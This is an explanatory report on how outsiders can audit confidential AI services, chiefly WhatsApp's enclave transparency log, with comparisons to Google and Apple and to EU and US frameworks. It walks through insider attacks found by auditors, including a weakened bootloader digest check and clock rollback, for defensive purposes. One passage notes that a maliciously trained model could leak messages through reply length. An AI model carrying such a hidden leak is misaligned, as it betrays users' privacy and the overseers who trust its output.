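The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) covers isolation and keys more specifically than the other documents do. The European Commission published it to help developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Its security measures apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois and New York.

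Developers that sign the code agree to set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to resist, including insiders. An appendix lists measures for protecting unreleased weights. Developers should encrypt stored weights, keep the encryption keys in secure hardware and decrypt the weights only into temporary memory for legitimate use. Where appropriate, they should run models in enclaves with remote attestation. These measures closely resemble the controls that Trail of Bits and NCC Group examined, although they protect the developer's model rather than the user's messages.

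The code also lists independent external security reviews as one way to check these protections, but a developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. A signature therefore does not prove that the developer uses enclaves or that an outsider has tested them. Signing is also voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused and has to show compliance with the Act in other ways.

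### Voluntary commitments

In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, and an external auditor of "internal controls" could do anything from checking that policies exist to attacking a sandbox. Whether the auditor examines isolation and keys will depend on the scope each company agrees to.

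Developers' own safety frameworks vary in the same way. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes regular third-party audits among the security controls for its more dangerous models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses security levels from the research organisation RAND, which describe how capable an attacker the defences should withstand. These levels are useful for an auditor's threat model, but they don't commit Google to hiring an auditor.

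The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that applied for most of 2025 called for independent checks of the threat models and security controls for its more capable models. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026. Under the New York and Illinois laws, a large developer that materially changes its framework will have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer could still remove a promise to have outsiders test its key handling.

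## Can outsiders check that the audited system is the one running?

Meta now releases a new base image for WhatsApp's enclaves about once a week, mostly to include Linux kernel fixes, so the versions that Trail of Bits and NCC Group examined in early 2025 were replaced long ago. To rely on those audits today, an outsider needs a way to find out what replaced the audited versions.

### How a transparency log works

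WhatsApp uses a transparency log, a public record of software digests. Meta describes the process in its white paper:

1. Meta builds a new image, archives a copy for researchers and sends its digest to Cloudflare.
2. Cloudflare adds the digest to the log and returns a signature with the date.
3. Meta starts the image in an enclave and supplies the signature with it.
4. A phone connects and learns the enclave's measurement through remote attestation. The app contains Cloudflare's public key, and it sends nothing unless Cloudflare has signed that measurement.
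5. Meta releases the image to researchers, who can compare it with the log and look for malicious code.

Software companies have long signed releases with their own keys. This stops anyone without the key from signing a release, but an insider who controls it can sign a special version for one target without anyone else ever seeing it. The log is supposed to prevent this by making public every version that phones accept.

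Cloudflare does not evaluate the software, so it would sign a malicious image if Meta submitted one. Hess and colleagues call the standard "eventual transparency", meaning that an image may contain malicious code as long as somebody is likely to find it eventually. The log can therefore deter an insider who fears exposure, but only if researchers can get the images and recognise what is wrong with them.

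Trail of Bits found six gaps in this system, and NCC Group independently reported the missing expiry dates (finding THQ).

| Gap | Status in August 2025 | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders could not rebuild the images from source (TOB-WAPI-18) | Partly fixed | They still couldn't |
| Digests of private folders left out the file names (TOB-WAPI-19) | Not fixed | An engineer could rename files after a review |
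| The app ignored the log's categories (TOB-WAPI-20) | Fixed | An enclave could still connect to the wrong type of approved enclave |
| Approvals never expired (TOB-WAPI-21, THQ) | Fixed | An old image stayed valid for up to three weeks |
| A failed check did not stop the service (TOB-WAPI-23) | Fixed | None reported |
| The log depended on one honest operator (TOB-WAPI-27) | Not fixed | Outsiders had to trust Cloudflare's account of the log's history |

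### Rebuilding an image from source

A researcher who has only a finished image must work backwards from machine code, where changing a single instruction can be enough to create a back door. A reproducible build makes the job much easier because the researcher can read the source code, build it, and check that the result has the same digest as the image in the log. Many ordinary builds fail this test for innocent reasons. For example, the build tools may record the time or pack files in a different order.

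WhatsApp's images combined public Linux packages with programs that Meta had compiled internally. Meta's engineers compiled the bootloader by hand, and the release process fetched it from internal storage without checking where it came from. Hess and colleagues describe how one developer could have exploited this:

1. The developer replaces the bootloader with an altered version. The genuine one compares the full 32-byte digest of each start-up file with the expected value, but the altered one compares only the first 4 bytes.
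2. The developer slips it into a legitimate release. It behaves normally in tests, so Meta approves the new measurement and Cloudflare signs it.
3. The developer writes a malicious initial file system and keeps making small changes until the first 4 bytes of its digest match.
4. The altered bootloader accepts this file system, which gives the developer full control of the enclave. The measurement still matches the log because it covers the expected digests, which the developer has left alone.

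Four bytes can take 2³² values, or about 4.3 billion. A computer that tried a million versions a second would find a match in about 72 minutes on average. Matching all 32 bytes would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, which is impossible in practice.

Hess and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that anyone, including Meta's own security engineers, would ever discover such a change. They recommended that Meta build everything automatically and require two people from separate teams to approve each new log entry, one to answer for the change and the other to confirm that the digest came from the automated build. Bakos Lang and colleagues also advised Meta to restrict who can submit software to Cloudflare.

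Meta now builds each program from recorded source code or checks it against a recorded digest, which makes it harder for a single engineer to insert an altered file. It also moved its model server to vLLM, an open-source program. These changes mainly help Meta check its own work. At the last fix review, outsiders still could not rebuild a complete image.

### Getting the images in time

Outsiders therefore have to study the finished images, and access to them may have narrowed. In 2025, Bakos Lang and colleagues expected Meta to make the enclave and container images available to anyone who accepted its terms. In its 2026 white paper, Meta promises them to "eligible researchers".

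Researchers may also see an image too late. If it contains a fix for a flaw that another company has disclosed to Meta in confidence, Meta withholds the image until the companies have agreed to publish, typically within 90 days. But approvals for base images expire after a few weeks, so an image could handle users' messages and go out of service before any researcher saw it. A researcher could still expose a back door afterwards, but by then it could already have leaked users' messages.

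Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta commit to a maximum delay in releasing images and, if it had to withhold one for longer, hire an independent reviewer to examine the changes and publish the result. They also asked for open-source tools that would let researchers download an image, run it on a public cloud and check its measurement against the log. With weekly releases, someone also has to collect and archive the images automatically, because few researchers will start from scratch every week.

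### Categories and expiry dates

Cloudflare keeps separate logs for different kinds of software. At the time of the audit, these included test logs that nobody monitored, and the app accepted an entry from any of them. A Meta engineer could have recorded a malicious image in a test log, where few access controls applied, and then used it to handle real requests. Meta fixed this by giving the app a list of trusted log categories.

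The 2026 white paper describes a stricter rule, in which each connection has its own policy. The phone accepts approvals only from the category for the orchestrator. If the app enforces this as described, it also stops requests from reaching an approved enclave of the wrong type.

Expiry dates are harder to enforce between two enclaves than on a phone, because a hostile host may control an enclave's clock. Suppose Cloudflare signed an image on 1 March and its approval lasts three weeks. On 1 June, an insider starts the old image and sets the orchestrator's clock back to 10 March, so that the approval looks valid. Bakos Lang and colleagues suggested having the phone send its own time with each request, and Meta adopted this. The orchestrator now uses the later of the two times and accepts an approval only if

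max(t_enclave, t_phone) − t_signed ≤ validity period

The phone's clock shows 1 June, so the orchestrator rejects the old image.

Meta can also cancel an approval early by adding the image to a revocation list. It publishes a new list every three hours, and Cloudflare's signature on each list expires after 24 hours. An insider could keep showing phones an older list that omits the cancelled image, but for no more than a day. That is much shorter than the three weeks an approval can otherwise last, but it depends on Meta knowing about the flaw and revoking the image promptly.

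Trail of Bits also confirmed by testing that the main service no longer starts if the enclave's check on private files fails.

### Why a signature is not an inclusion proof

Meta's design documents called Cloudflare's signature an "inclusion proof". Bakos Lang and colleagues objected that the term normally means a proof that an entry is in an append-only log, usually one built as a Merkle tree. A Merkle tree combines many digests into one. For a log with four entries, a, b, c and d, the operator computes

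p = H(a, b)

q = H(c, d)

R = H(p, q)

and publishes R, the root. To prove that c is in the log, the operator sends the phone d and p. The phone computes H(c, d) to get q, then computes H(p, q) and checks that the result equals R. Nobody can feasibly construct such a proof for a digest that was not in the tree. The proofs are also short: for a log with a million entries, the phone needs only about 20 digests.

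A signature on c proves only that someone with Cloudflare's private key signed it. Cloudflare could sign c, give the signature to Meta and leave c out of the public log. The phone would accept the image, and researchers would not know it existed. Anyone who stole Cloudflare's private key could do the same.

An inclusion proof would still require some trust, because Cloudflare could keep two trees and show one root to researchers and another to a chosen phone. To catch this, phones and researchers have to compare roots or rely on independent witnesses to do it. The comparison is easy because a root is usually 32 bytes long. As the log grows, the operator can also prove that a new tree contains all the old entries unchanged.

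Hess and colleagues described a related weakness in the log's history. Cloudflare numbers and signs each entry separately, and nothing links one entry to the next. Cloudflare could give one researcher one digest for entry 500 and later give another researcher a different one. They would notice only if they compared that entry. A list published every three hours adds 2,920 entries a year by itself, so comparing them all takes some work.

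The auditors suggested including the previous digest in each new one. If T is the new entry and D the digest of the log so far, then

D_new = H(D_old, T)

Two researchers with the same latest digest would then know they have the same history. For the longer term, the auditors recommended a Merkle tree.

They rated the finding informational because their scope excluded collusion between Meta and Cloudflare. Meta replied that an attack would need both companies, and that future versions would let outsiders verify the log without trusting a particular third party. Its October 2026 white paper still describes "a simple log maintained by a third party" with no Merkle tree. The paper also calls the log append-only, but outsiders have to trust Cloudflare on that. Meta's wording is now more accurate, since it uses the term "transparency proof" and defines it as evidence that the log provider signed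 a digest.

WhatsApp can also produce a transparency report, which Meta defines as a record, stored on the user's phone, of the data and transparency evidence for an interaction. If the report includes the signed digests, a user could look for them in the public log. A signed digest with no matching entry would be strong evidence that Cloudflare had approved something in secret.

### Google and Apple

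Google's technical brief on Private AI Compute links to instructions for a published ledger and to the source code of Oak, the open-source project that includes the service's connection library. Outsiders can therefore study some of the code that protects a request. If they can see only digests of the remaining software, they can tell when it changes but not what it does. That would also limit what researchers could examine under the planned bug bounty.

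The ledger also seems to be a weaker check than WhatsApp's log. In the design NCC Group audited in 2025, the phone relied on Borg Prime instead of comparing the servers' measurements with a public record itself. Google could therefore run software missing from the ledger, and the phone would still send it requests.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or other Apple device. Apple announced it in 2024, and it initially ran on servers with Apple's own chips. The device encrypts a request only for servers whose software appears in a public log, and Apple promised to publish the software image of every production release within 90 days. Later that year, Apple released tools that let researchers check the log's consistency and run the server software on a Mac with a demonstration model. It also published the source code of some security components, but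 researchers still had to study much of the system as compiled programs, as they do with WhatsApp.

In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) explains that these servers use Intel's TDX processors and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs to protect data in use. Google's Titan chip helps check that each machine starts with the right software. Users whose requests go to these servers therefore depend on several more companies than when Apple designed the main hardware itself.

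Apple and Google also developed an open-source host stack, the software that runs the machine around the enclaves. This could let researchers examine the host software, which WhatsApp's log does not cover because Meta's design treats the host as hostile and does not measure it. But Patil and Lagar-Cavilla do not say whether researchers can reproduce the host software from its source, or whether Apple devices check that the servers are running it. If either safeguard is missing, a researcher could approve the published code while Google ran something else.

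| Service | What outsiders can inspect | Does the user's device check the log? |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp Private Processing | Log entries; finished images, for eligible researchers | Yes |
| Google Private AI Compute | A published ledger; the source code of Oak | Not in the design audited in 2025 |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's servers | The log, software images, research tools and some source code, under the terms Apple set in 2024 | Yes |
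| Apple Private Cloud Compute, on Google Cloud | An open-source host stack, according to Google | Google's announcement does not say |

By these criteria, Apple's original service gives outsiders the most evidence to check. Meta could narrow the gap without publishing all its source code by opening its images to any researcher and adopting a log whose history outsiders can verify.

### Models and prompts

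Meta publishes digests of its models and system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's messages) but keeps the files themselves private. Hess and colleagues attribute this to the files' "sensitive nature" and list a leak of proprietary model weights among the threats they considered. But that threat did not apply to every model in WhatsApp's service. At the time of the audits, the summaries came from a version of Llama 3 that anyone could download, while the model that checked them was internal to Meta.

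Meta also argues that the private files contain no code and so cannot take over an enclave. But they can still change what users receive. An altered prompt could make the model leave things out of a summary, and a maliciously trained model could leak information through the length of its replies. The boundary between code and data may also be less clear than Meta suggests. Its log categories include an "LLM runtime kernel cache", which probably holds small compiled programs for the GPU. Meta does not say whether researchers can inspect this cache.

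In 2025 Meta planned to show the private files to outside reviewers under confidentiality agreements. Bakos Lang and colleagues found it harder to argue for the benefit of logging these files, because the public can see only a digest. They recommended a precise framework for the reviews, especially recurring ones, so that each reviewer would test whether the model and prompts behave as Meta claims. Meta expects to update its models at irregular intervals, and a review of one model provides little evidence about its replacement. The auditors also suggested publishing the code that loads the private files into the enclaves, so that outsiders could check how the enclaves use them.

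They also proposed escrow, in which Meta would deposit a copy of each private file with an independent organisation that would keep it secret. If someone later suspected that a model had leaked messages, an investigator could compute the deposited copy's digest, compare it with the log and examine exactly what the enclave had been running. Escrow would stop Meta from destroying or replacing the evidence, but it would not detect a harmful model by itself.

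Meta does not appear to have adopted escrow. Its 2026 white paper describes the private files as "maintained internally", and its transparency chapter does not mention outside reviewers for them. Escrow would work poorly until Meta adds the missing file names to its digests. Without those names, an investigator could confirm which prompts were in the folder but not which one the enclave had used.
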